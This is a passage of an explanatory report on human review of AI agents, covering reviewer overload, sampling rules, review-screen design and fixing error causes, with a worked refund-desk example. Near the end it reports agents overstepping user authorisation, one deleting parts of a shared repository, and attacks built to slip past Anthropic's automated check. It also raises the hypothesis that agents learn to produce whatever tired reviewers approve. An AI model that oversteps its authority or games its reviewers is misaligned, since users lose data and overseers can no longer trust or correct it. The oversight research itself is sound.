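The best measurements of overloaded reviewers come from programming, where AI writes code faster than people can read it. Developers submit each change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before the project accepts it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. It draws on 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

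| | Early in the study | By the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human-written review comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer's load doubled. Changes that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, after adjustment for size, author and month. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, though many defects don't lead to a reversal. Reviewing less may have done little harm, or the harm may not have shown up yet.

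Open-source projects show a similar strain. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, the approval rate rose from 30% to 37%, and reviewers wrote comments less often. Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers had grown used to approving, but the study did not measure code quality, so approvals may have risen because the agents' code improved.

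*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), by contrast, found that agents' pull requests on public projects had a shorter median time to acceptance than human ones in every month it covered. Fast acceptance doesn't prove that reviewers are keeping up, though, because the paper also found that agents' changes were more likely to go in without any review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster acceptance for every agent it examined, and suggests that their changes may be smaller and more focused.

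The extra work often falls on people who did not ask for the AI. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied Microsoft's open-source projects after the release of GitHub Copilot, an early programming assistant. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer code contributions of their own. The cost k1 should therefore include the value of the work reviewers would otherwise have done, which for a scarce expert may be much more than an hour's salary.

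A company can also slow the agent down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. If the queue exceeds that limit, the system should delay actions, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. *The Final Bottleneck* describes a stricter version at Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from anyone not already trusted.

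### Rare errors weaken the case for review twice

If the refund agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, an 80% reviewer saves $0.24 per claim instead of $2.40. If the reviewer also starts to miss more because errors are rare, as people did in the search experiments, the saving falls again. At a catch rate of 50%, it is:

0.002 × 0.5 × $150 = $0.15

The agent's improvement alone cuts the value of review to a tenth, and the lower catch rate cuts it further, to a sixteenth. Each review still costs $2.

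A reviewer who never gets tired might also catch a smaller share of errors when they are rare, because a long search is no longer worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who takes five minutes on average to find an error, if there is one, and ten minutes to repair it. Missing an error loses ten hours. The best policy is to spend less time on each draft as the AI improves, and to stop checking once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Under this policy, the reviewer catches 58% of errors when 2% of drafts are wrong, but only 15% when 1% are. In both cases 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, so a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate until its error rate falls below 0.85%.

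Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer that could check nine figures in each brief against company filings. When the reviewer was given the true error rate, it tended to check either everything or nothing, and switched close to the break-even point. When Lijo told it that errors were a tenth as common as they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before. The result comes from one AI model with explicit costs in its instructions, so people may respond differently. But a company that tells its reviewers an agent is "99.9% accurate" should make sure the figure is true.

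Review can still have value beyond the errors it stops. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) simulates a system in which reviewing a case can improve the person's skill, and a successful correction can improve the AI on later cases. At the refund desk, the 60% reviewer loses $2,000 a month. If the corrections help staff remove a cause of 40 errors a month, the company gains $6,000 in every later month. A random sample might reveal the same cause at lower cost, so this benefit justifies full review only while the company is learning more from it than it would from a sample.

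### Irreversible actions

An average loss doesn't show how much losses vary from year to year. Suppose the deletion agent handles 1,200 accounts a year. Without review, it makes an average of 1.2 wrong deletions a year, which cost the company $60,000. In about 30% of years it makes none, which could easily persuade a manager that review is a waste of money. With a reviewer who catches 60% of wrong deletions, the company still has a 38% chance each year of at least one $50,000 loss.

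For larger losses, the average is a bad guide. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $20 million costs $20 per action on average, and so does a 10% chance of losing $200. A company can pay for the $200 mistakes out of its revenue, but a single $20 million loss might bankrupt it before later actions could make the money back. The company also can't measure such a small risk, because by the 3/n rule it would need three million cases without an error. If it guesses the risk and is wrong by a factor of ten, its estimate of the value of review will be wrong by the same factor.

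The company should therefore first ask whether it could survive and undo the worst mistake. If it couldn't, it should take the action away from the agent or make it reversible. The deletion agent could hide accounts for 30 days before erasing them. If that lowers the cost of a mistake from $50,000 to $200, each review saves only 12 cents, and the company can stop reviewing deletions as long as customers notice a missing account within 30 days.

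Some actions will remain irreversible, such as sending confidential files to a stranger. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, novel or directed outside the organisation. People should review irreversible actions even when the measured error rate is low. Review alone is weak protection if the reviewer misses 40% of errors, so the company also needs to limit what the agent can do.

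### Count the harm to other people

The rule gives a different answer if k2 includes only the company's losses. Suppose half of the refund agent's 200 errors are wrong payments that cost the company $150 each, and half are wrong refusals that each cost the company $10 in complaints and the customer $140. Counting everyone's losses, the average error costs $150, so the reviewer who catches 80% of errors prevents $24,000 in losses and costs $20,000. Counting only the company's losses, the average is $80 and the reviewer saves $12,800, which is less than the review costs. The company would therefore drop the review, and its customers would lose the $11,200 it would have saved them.

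A wrong refusal may even look profitable, because the company keeps the refund. The person who sets k2 should therefore list everyone an error can hurt and estimate their losses, including time spent on appeals. Complaints are a poor basis for the estimate because many customers never complain. Some harms, such as wrongly losing a home or liberty, have no credible price. The company should treat actions that can cause them like irreversible actions instead of making up a number.

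A company's accounts can also leave out reviewers' time. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners about AI-written pull requests. Respondents did not reject them on principle, but wanted the contributor to explain and test the change and take responsibility for it afterwards. If the contributor doesn't, the reviewer has to do that work.

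### Sample and switch

Deming's rule depends on the error rate, which can change. A company that stops full review therefore needs to review a random sample to find out whether the rate has risen above the break-even point again. Military buyers faced the same problem with suppliers and wrote rules for switching between levels of inspection.

The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) covers services, records and administrative procedures as well as goods. Inspectors take a random sample from each batch and reject the batch if the sample contains too many defects. They then change the level of inspection as follows:

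- from normal to tightened after rejecting two batches out of five or fewer in a row
- from tightened back to normal after accepting five in a row
- from normal to reduced after accepting ten in a row with few defects in total, if production is steady
- from reduced back to normal after rejecting one batch, or if production becomes irregular

If inspectors reject five batches under tightened inspection, they stop accepting the product until the supplier has corrected the problem. They apply the rules separately to each class of defect, so they do not relax the checks on brakes when a supplier has a good record on scratches. The department warns that the plans do not suit products with only a few defects per million.

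The department cancelled the standard in 1995, but Quality Magazine notes that a civilian version continues it. The international standard ISO 2859-1 has almost the same rules, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*. A later military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, adds that inspection may return from tightened to normal only if someone has corrected the cause of the defects. Without that condition, a supplier could return to normal inspection after five batches that passed by chance.

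Critics complained that an earlier version treated good suppliers too harshly and was hard to administer. Brown and Rutemiller, in *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics*, tested simpler rules that ignore the total number of defects. In one plan with an acceptable defect rate of 0.4%, the original rules accepted 86% of batches at that rate and the simpler rules accepted 87%. When the defect rate was three times as high, both accepted 23%. A company can therefore use simpler rules that its staff will remember.

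Office work does not always come in batches. *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production* (Girshick, 1948) describes a plan that the US Census Bureau used for clerks who coded forms and punched cards. Applied to refunds, the plan might have a checker read one random claim from every 20 until finding five errors. If that took at least 500 checks, the checker starts again. If it took only 300, the checker reads every claim in the next 200 groups of 20 before going back to sampling.

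With these numbers, the plan limits escaped errors to a long-run average of 0.95%, however unstable the agent is. If the agent gets 2% wrong, the checker reads about half of all claims. But the guarantee holds only if checkers catch every error in the claims they read. Girshick also warned that a good average can hide bad stretches, since many errors can pass before the sample reveals them.

### A switching rule for the refund agent

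Suppose the company has lowered the agent's error rate to 0.8%, and its reviewers catch 80% of errors. Reviewing a claim now saves $0.96 on average and costs $2. The break-even error rate is $2 / (0.8 × $150), or about 1.7%, so the company can review a sample of claims instead of all of them as long as the rate stays well below that. The company receives about 2,500 claims a week. Each week, judges check a random sample of the agent's original decisions. In a normal week they check 250, and the agent fails the check if they find five or more errors.

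| Level | What people check | When the level changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 250 random claims a week | To full review after two failed weeks out of five; to reduced after ten passed weeks in a row |
| Reduced | 100 random claims a week; three errors fail the week | To normal after one failed week, or when the model, its instructions or the mix of claims changes |
| Full review | Every claim before it takes effect; judges still check 250 | To normal after five passed weeks in a row, if staff have corrected the cause; to stopped after five failed weeks |
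| Stopped | Staff decide every claim themselves | To full review once staff have repaired the agent |

The chance that a normal week fails depends on the agent's true error rate:

| True error rate | Chance that the week fails |
| --- | --- |
| 0.8% | 5% |
| 2% | 56% |
| 3% | 87% |
| 4% | 97% |

At an error rate of 0.8%, two weeks out of five fail by bad luck only about once every two years. If the rate jumps to 3%, the company has a 76% chance of starting full review after two weeks. An agent that stays at 2% has less than a 2% chance of passing any five weeks in a row, and is typically stopped after about nine weeks of full review. The deadline keeps the company from paying for inspection indefinitely instead of repairing the agent. If the company can't operate without the agent, it could require a senior manager to approve each further month of full review.

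People still review every large claim. The company should also keep the cutoff for large claims secret and change it from time to time, or fraudsters will ask for amounts just under it.

Reviewing a sample of 1,000 claims a month costs $2,000 at the normal review price, or $6,000 if careful judging takes three times as long. Reviewing all 10,000 claims costs $20,000. But the company must be able to start full review at short notice. At three minutes per claim, full review takes 500 hours a month, the work of about three full-time people. If the company can't find these reviewers in time, it has to limit the agent to the number of claims its existing reviewers can read.

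## Set up human review so that it can work

Once a company chooses which actions people will review, it must decide what reviewers see, when they see it, how long they have and what they can do about an error. Researchers have tested several of these choices. Some features that reviewers ask for, such as explanations and confidence scores, can make them miss more errors.

### Show the evidence before the agent's explanation

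Reading an agent's explanation is quicker than reading the file behind its decision. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how relying on an explanation affects people's ability to check an AI's answers. In the study, 162 people checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, and the third had an AI's explanation.

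| What people saw | Time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns follow from the share of answers each group accepted and the share it judged correctly. Overall accuracy was 81% to 86% in all three groups, so a company that measured only accuracy might have chosen the explanation because people worked faster with it. The AI that wrote the explanations was told to justify each answer, although participants believed it was checking the answers. Its explanations were therefore much like an agent's defence of its own decision. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so a refund clerk may read more carefully.

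In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues found a similar pattern at Google DeepMind. They showed people different parts of a fact-checking AI's output for the 280 sentences it was least confident about. People who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people without help. Those who also saw its reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so they gained nothing overall. Adding a confidence score did not fix this, even though the scores were fairly accurate.

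In a later round, when the participants had more practice, showing them quotations as evidence no longer helped, and showing them the full output with its verdict and confidence score made them less accurate. A company should therefore retest its review screen as its staff gain experience.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested another idea, showing people arguments for and against the AI's answer. Jain and colleagues report that in earlier research such explanations led people to accept the AI's errors less often but reject its correct answers more often. In their own experiment, opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt.

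Agents also produce long logs of their steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display meant to make these logs easier to check. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant screenshots. Twelve people used both this display and the ordinary log. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. But with the new display, their average confidence in the wrong answers they approved rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

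One likely reason is that the display put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if the report was false. Twelve people are too few to rule out a real improvement, but a company can still avoid this fault. For example, a refund screen should show a tick beside "receipt matches order" only if a check against the order database confirms it.

The reviewer also needs to know what to look for. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 36 people overseeing a programming agent were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of tests that would have exposed them. A refund clerk should have a short list of the agent's known errors, such as misread dates, and the documents that reveal them.

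### Record the reviewer's judgment first

A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's answer cannot simply copy it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that making people think before they accept advice ("cognitive forcing") reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Cognitive forcing mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking, and the study found a trade-off between performance and how much people liked the system.

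The physician study described earlier found no such benefit, and its participants abandoned some correct first judgments. A company could prevent this by having software compare the reviewer's first judgment with the agent's decision and send any disagreement to a second person. The experiment didn't test this arrangement, so the company would have to do so with planted errors. It also takes longer than reading a proposal, so it suits only high-stakes decisions.

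### Stop the agent before the irreversible step

A person can approve an agent's whole plan, each step, or both. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared these options in a study of 248 people with six simulated tasks, including payments and flight bookings.

Editing made good plans worse. Three plans that started with a perfect quality score of 5 averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after people edited them. Editing did improve a faulty plan that had put two transactions into one step, but at most 13% of the people who could edit it got the right result. Correcting individual steps helped most in a task where the agent tended to choose the wrong itinerary. About 22% of people who could correct steps succeeded, compared with about 5% of those who couldn't. Across all six tasks, neither editing plans nor correcting steps clearly improved results, and both added to people's workload.

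These results come from an early agent, but they suggest that people help most when they have a specific error to correct. Reviewing the plan makes sense for a long, unusual task, where a wrong approach could waste hours. The refund agent follows much the same plan for every claim, so its reviewers should look at the individual payment.

Reviewers must approve a large refund before the money moves. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a request for approval after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and deletions that people can undo. The agent should only draft a large refund, and the payment system should block it until an approval is recorded. If a payment has an earlier timestamp than its approval, the control has failed.

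### Leave enough time to check

Reviewers given too many cases may not attempt the review the company wants. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in which 12 experienced graders had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had marked, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started to regrade every answer, then realised they couldn't finish. They described feeling frustrated, bored or useless.

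Other experiments give a rough idea of a realistic pace. People in the DeepMind experiments checked about 25 sentences an hour in the first round and 13 or 14 in later ones. Reviewers of the web agent's work took almost four minutes per task, with a soft limit of five. None of these experiments tested how pace affects the catch rate. A company can test this by giving reviewers the same mix of planted errors at two speeds.

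### Give reviewers the power to refuse

The oversight framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates noticing a problem from acting on it. To notice a problem, people need the right information and must be able to detect and interpret the warning signs in it. To act, they need authority, skill, willingness and an understanding of the situation, and the intervention must be feasible without unacceptable drawbacks. A clerk may have written authority to stop a refund, but if every refusal requires a two-page report and counts against a daily target, the clerk will probably approve doubtful claims.

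Reviewers may also be unwilling to correct an error out of sympathy for the person it benefits. One participant in the grading workshops felt guilty about taking away points that the AI had wrongly awarded, because the student would have kept them if nobody had checked. A reviewer may feel the same about stopping a customer's refund. If reviewers regularly correct wrong refusals but rarely stop wrong payments, guilt could be the reason.

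Reviewers also need more choices than "approve" and "reject". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service for building agents that can return control to a person, who can change the details or add information before the action goes ahead. Someone reviewing a refund, for example, should be able to correct the amount or ask the customer for a missing receipt.

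A reviewer's refusal should not automatically reverse the agent's decision. People in the three-paragraph group wrongly rejected 16% of correct answers. If reviewers stopped the same share of the 380 correct decisions on large claims, they would affect about 61 customers a month. A second person should settle each disagreement, tell the reviewer the result and record the reason so that staff can look for the cause.

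### Why agents may wear reviewers down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), argues that these problems get worse with use: "oversight degrades the overseer".

They argue that someone overseeing an agent has to pursue their own goal, approve actions, follow the plan and foresee its consequences, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read. Current interfaces are built around the agent's processing instead of the person's needs. People therefore take shortcuts, such as treating fluent writing as a sign of accuracy or assuming that the agent will do exactly what its plan describes. Because the agent rarely needs correcting, they also lose track of what it is doing and get less practice at the work.

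Training could make the problem worse if developers treat approvals as evidence of success. Agents may then learn to produce whatever tired reviewers approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make reviewers even less careful.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Experiments on vigilance and approval support the claim that attention suffers. The evidence that overseeing agents erodes skill comes largely from self-reports and research on other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The training loop is a hypothesis, and the paper calls it "potential".

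Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies:

| Group | Interface features and organisational rules |
| --- | --- |
| Friction | Record the reviewer's view first; let people choose when to see the AI's output; ask what evidence would change their mind; require verification before consequential steps |
| Choice of decisions | Limit what the agent may do alone; present related actions as one batch; automate checks that need no judgment |
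| Monitoring | Track review times, disagreements and requests for evidence; plant errors; audit past decisions; compare the agent's summaries with its action logs |
| Training | Have people do the task without AI; teach them the AI's typical errors and the signs of their own fatigue |
| Scheduling | Enforce breaks, rotate tasks and share long or high-stakes work between shifts |
| Roles | Choose people who know the work and do not benefit from approval; remove targets that reward speed |

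Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents act instead of only returning results, and that agents' abilities change faster than people can adjust. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will be enough. They reply that explanations can mislead and that no interface can relieve a reviewer's exhaustion. The web-agent experiment supports this reply, because a better display did not change the number of errors caught. The third objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this depends on future advances and that approvals from inattentive people are poor training data.

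The paper doesn't test its remedies, and the evidence on requiring reviewers to make their own judgment first is mixed. Monitoring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and reviewers may try to get around it. For example, a clerk who knows that quick approvals look suspicious can leave a file open for two minutes without reading it.

Gaube and colleagues put more weight on how an organisation divides the work. Their framework has real-time overseers who correct individual outputs, systemic overseers who look for patterns and change the system, and compliance staff who enforce rules. Real-time overseers therefore don't have to detect slow changes that can't be seen in any single file. Gaube and colleagues tried their planning template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers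 might each leave responsibility to the other. The template can therefore expose gaps in a design, but they did not measure whether fewer errors went undetected when it was used.

Participants in the grading workshops wanted a clear role, insight into the AI, meaningful work and contact with colleagues. Two of the four groups designed screens without an accept or reject decision for each test, so that reviewers would stop regrading every test. This design suits a supervisor looking for patterns among small refunds, but a large payment should require explicit approval. Participants also asked for explanations and confidence scores, which did not improve accuracy in the DeepMind experiment. A company should ask reviewers what makes the job tolerable, but also test how each feature affects their ability to catch errors.

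### Keep reviewers in practice

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues explain it, the more a system can do, the less its operators practise and the less they know about its current state. They are then least prepared for the unusual cases when they have to step in. At the refund desk, a clerk hired after the agent was introduced may never have settled an ordinary claim, but has to judge the most difficult ones.

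Checking AI work does not always erode skill. In the DeepMind experiments, people working without assistance were right 75% of the time in the first round and 83% in the last, after the group had gained practice. They had to research each sentence, however, and a clerk who only reads the agent's summary doesn't get that practice.

New reviewers should therefore first learn to settle claims without the agent. Experienced reviewers should settle some claims without it every week, and a colleague should mark the results. If their unaided accuracy falls over several months, they need more practice, even if they still catch the planted errors.

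### Warning signs in the approval records

Approval records can show that review is failing, but most warning signs also have an innocent explanation:

| What the records show | Possible problem | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers approve almost everything | They approve by reflex | Whether they catch planted errors |
| They decide within seconds | They have not read the file | Which documents they opened |
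| Complex files take no longer than simple ones | They skim the complex ones | Catch rates for each type of file |
| They disagree with the agent less often over time | They are tired or trust it too much | Whether a random sample shows that the agent has improved |
| They request no more evidence for large claims than for small ones | They have stopped investigating | Whether the first screen already contains what they need |

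The first sign is easier to interpret if you know how many refusals to expect. The agent gets 20 of its 400 large claims wrong each month, so reviewers who catch 60% of these errors should stop about 12, and an approval rate of 97% would be normal. They would stop four or fewer by chance in less than 1% of months, so a count that low probably means that either the agent has improved or the reviewers are missing more errors.

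### A specification for the largest refunds

Suppose the company wants a stricter review of these 400 claims, whether the agent proposes to pay or refuse them. It could write the following rules:

| Choice | Rule | Record that shows failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | The agent drafts the decision, and the payment system holds it until a person approves it | A payment or refusal goes out before approval |
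| Evidence | The first screen shows the claim, receipt, order history and policy, taken directly from the company's systems | Reviewers approve without opening the receipt |
| First judgment | The reviewer enters the amount owed before seeing the agent's answer | Someone edits the amount after the answer appears |
| Pace | At most six claims an hour, in sessions of no more than 30 minutes | Reviewers decide in under two minutes, or the queue grows |
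| Authority | Reviewers can change the amount, request documents or pause the agent's large claims; they have no approval target | Reviewers report a problem but the agent keeps running |
| Disagreement | A second person decides within one working day, without knowing which answer came from the agent | Cases pass the deadline, or the second person nearly always picks the agent's answer |
| Skill | New reviewers pass a test on 40 old claims; everyone repeats it twice a year with new cases | Scores fall |
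| Testing | The company plants eight past errors a month, with changed details | Reviewers catch fewer than 70% over a year |

The company receives about 20 large claims per working day. If each claim takes ten minutes, three reviewers sharing the work would each spend just over an hour a day on it. They also stay in practice because they judge every claim before seeing the agent's answer.

The review in the earlier calculation took three minutes and cost $2 per claim, or $40 an hour. It prevented 12 errors and produced a net gain of $11,800 a month. Suppose a stricter review takes ten minutes per claim and catches 16 of the 20 errors, but reviewers also disagree with 5% of the agent's 380 correct decisions. The second person then has 35 disagreements to settle. If each takes another ten minutes, the whole process takes 72.5 hours a month and costs $2,900. If the second person always decides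 correctly, the company prevents $16,800 in losses, for a net gain of $13,900 before any cost of delay.

The stricter review is better than the cheaper one only if it catches at least 14 of the 20 errors, so the minimum catch rate is 70%. If reviewers catch fewer, the company should first find out which errors they miss. When a forged receipt deceives both the agent and the reviewer, the two won't disagree, so the company may need to check receipts automatically against the shop's sales records.

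## Lower the error rate by finding and removing causes

The refund agent will make about 200 errors again next month, however carefully people review the 400 large claims. To lower that number, the company has to find out what causes the errors. Suppose its staff trace 90 of the 200 to outdated policy text, 50 to the wrong customer record, 40 to arithmetic and 20 to other causes. If they replace the old text and use ordinary software for the arithmetic, 70 errors remain, which is fewer than the 80 missed by a reviewer who reads every claim and catches 60% of errors.

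The work runs in a cycle:

1. Record each action and the information behind it.
2. Judge a random sample and label each error with its cause.
3. Group the errors by cause and choose a cause to remove.
4. Make the fix, and store the failed cases as regression tests to rerun after every later change.
5. Release the new version to a few users and compare it with the old one.
6. If it is better, release it to everyone and start again.

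### Trace each error to its origin

The record of each claim should include the policy version the agent read, the customer record it opened and the result of every calculation. Without the policy version, staff can't tell whether the agent misread the current rules or correctly followed old ones.

Staff should label the first thing that went wrong, because the visible mistake is often only its result. For example, the agent might pay $80 instead of $60 because it opened the record of another customer with the same name. Better arithmetic wouldn't prevent this mistake. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) gives its AI judges the same rule and warns them that the model isn't always at fault. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists missing information and wrong information as separate causes of failure, alongside ignored instructions, endless loops and failed tool calls. Wrong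 information, such as an old policy page, can make an agent that reasons well look as if it reasons badly.

Taiichi Ohno, the engineer behind Toyota's production system, told his staff to ask "why" five times. At the refund desk, the agent refunded a final-sale item because it relied on last year's policy, which allowed the refund. The agent found that version because it was still in the company's search system, and it was still there because nobody had the job of removing old pages. Deleting the page would fix this error, but giving someone that job would also prevent others like it.

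AI can help read the logs. In *AgentFixer* (2026), an AI tool analyzed a 200-megabyte log and found that two agents had failed because they lacked the tools for the task. But AI models tend to mistake the step where an error shows up for its cause. When a language model looked for root causes in *AgentTrace* (2026), 82 of its 173 mistakes were of this kind. Staff should therefore check a sample of the AI's labels before they spend money on a fix.

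A company can start looking for causes with a few hundred labelled errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 11 broad causes and 26 narrower ones. A random sample of 50 runs included all 11 broad causes, and a sample of 200 included about 92% of the narrower ones. The rarest narrow causes appeared only in samples of thousands.

At a 2% error rate, finding 50 errors means checking about 2,500 random claims, which is as many as the agent handles in a week. A sample of that size would contain more errors from outdated policy text than from wrong customer records about 95% of the time. The 120 errors that reviewers stop each month take less work to collect, but they are a poor guide to which cause is most common, because reviewers notice some kinds of error more easily than others.

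### Decide which cause to remove first

The most common cause may not be the most expensive. In the earlier example, 20 of the 200 errors are on large claims and cost $1,050 each, while the other 180 cost $50 each. Suppose most of the large ones come from wrong customer records:

| Cause | Errors a month | On large claims | Monthly loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outdated policy text | 90 | 4 | $8,500 |
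| Wrong customer record | 50 | 12 | $14,500 |
| Arithmetic | 40 | 2 | $4,000 |
| Other | 20 | 2 | $3,000 |

Removing the policy and arithmetic errors saves $12,500 a month and leaves losses of $17,500. The 80 errors that escape full review cost $12,000 at the average of $150 each. Process improvement therefore leaves fewer errors than full review but larger losses. It is still cheaper overall, because reviewing all 10,000 claims costs another $20,000 a month, whereas the company pays for the fixes once and then for sampling.

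The company might still start with policy text and arithmetic if it can fix both within a week and needs months to clean up its customer database. Until the database is clean, human review of large claims gives some protection against the most expensive record errors.

### Make the mistake impossible where you can

Toyota's factories use mistake-proofing, or *poka-yoke*, a method the industrial engineer Shigeo Shingo developed in the 1960s. In his best-known example, workers at a switch factory sometimes forgot to insert one of two small springs, so Shingo had them put both springs in a dish before they started each switch. If a worker saw a spring left in the dish, they knew they had missed it and could still insert it. Other devices make a mistake impossible, such as a holder that a part fits into only the right way round.

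An instruction such as "never refund more than the customer paid" isn't mistake-proofing, because the agent may overlook it, just as the workers overlooked the spring. A payment system that rejects any larger amount is. The refund company can choose among several kinds of fix:

| Fix | At the refund desk | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better information | The agent can read only the current policy | It misreads the policy |
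| Calculation by ordinary software | The agent selects the items and a program works out the amount | It selects the wrong items |
| Narrower permissions | The agent can open only the record linked to the order number | The order number is wrong |
| Reversible actions | The payment system holds each refund for a day before sending it | Nobody notices the error that day |
| Test environment | New versions practise on a copy of the system with invented customers | Real customers send stranger claims |
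| Retraining | The supplier trains the model on corrected claims | Its behaviour on other claims changes too |
| Automated check | A program compares each receipt with the shop's sales records | The check stops valid claims or misses forged ones |

Having software do the calculations and narrowing the agent's permissions are the fixes most like Shingo's holder, because they take a wrong option away from the agent. An automated check is more like the dish of springs. It is still a form of inspection, but fatigue doesn't affect it. Retraining is usually the least predictable of these fixes, so it makes sense to try the others first, even if the error looks like a failure of the model.

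### Test a fix on the old errors and on new claims

Staff should turn each error they fix into a regression test by storing the claim with its correct decision. They should also store claims the agent already got right, so they notice if a fix makes it get those wrong. A single pass is weak evidence that an error is fixed, because an agent that still gets a claim wrong 20% of the time will pass one run 80% of the time. It will pass ten runs in a row only 11% of the time.

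The company can then run the new version in shadow mode, where it processes live claims without acting on them. Judges need to read only the claims on which the two versions disagree. If the fixes correct 130 errors and change little else, that is little more than 130 of the month's 10,000 claims. This comparison doesn't reveal errors that both versions make, so the company still needs its random sample.

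Some problems appear only when real customers depend on the result. If whoever approves changes agrees, the company could therefore let the new version decide a random tenth of the claims for a month. If the error rate has fallen from 2% to 0.7%, judging 1,000 claims from each version would show a statistically clear improvement about 70% of the time. Judging 250 from each probably wouldn't, because the expected difference is only about three errors.

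### How Anthropic improved its automated check

Anthropic used a similar cycle to develop the automated check in Claude Code, which stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the study of 1,053 testers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a log of internal incidents, including one in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted parts of a shared code repository. The company's staff tuned the check mainly to two causes for which they had real examples. The agent either goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to help, or misjudges how much an action will affect.

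In tests published in March 2026, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic tried to remove the most common cause of the misses by rewording the check's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits. False alarms do fairly little harm, because the agent can usually find another way to do the task. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

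Anthropic's August 2026 report describes another round of finding, fixing and retesting. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, looked for simulated attacks that got past the check and shared a set of them with Anthropic. Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo retested it with attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks make the result more convincing, because developers can adjust a check until it catches the attacks they already have. But the attacks were artificial and deliberately hard, so 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use. It also can't be compared with the 17% from March, which came from different cases.

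The evidence from real sessions is weaker. The rates of serious unintended harm given earlier, 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% under the automated check, cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. If those systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, that mode will have a lower percentage without being safer. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The rate was also lower under the automated check at the other levels of severity Anthropic tested.

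### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, used the improvement cycle on a tool called AI Consult, which looks for errors in clinicians' notes. There the person decides and the AI checks, the reverse of the refund desk. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda developed it. The first version, from February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda's staff found several causes and changed the tool:

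| Problem | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Clinicians had to ask for advice | The tool runs by itself and shows a green, yellow or red signal |
| Advice came after the clinician had already told the patient what would happen next | The tool checks each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moves on from it |
| Red alerts appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history | Penda relaxed the threshold |
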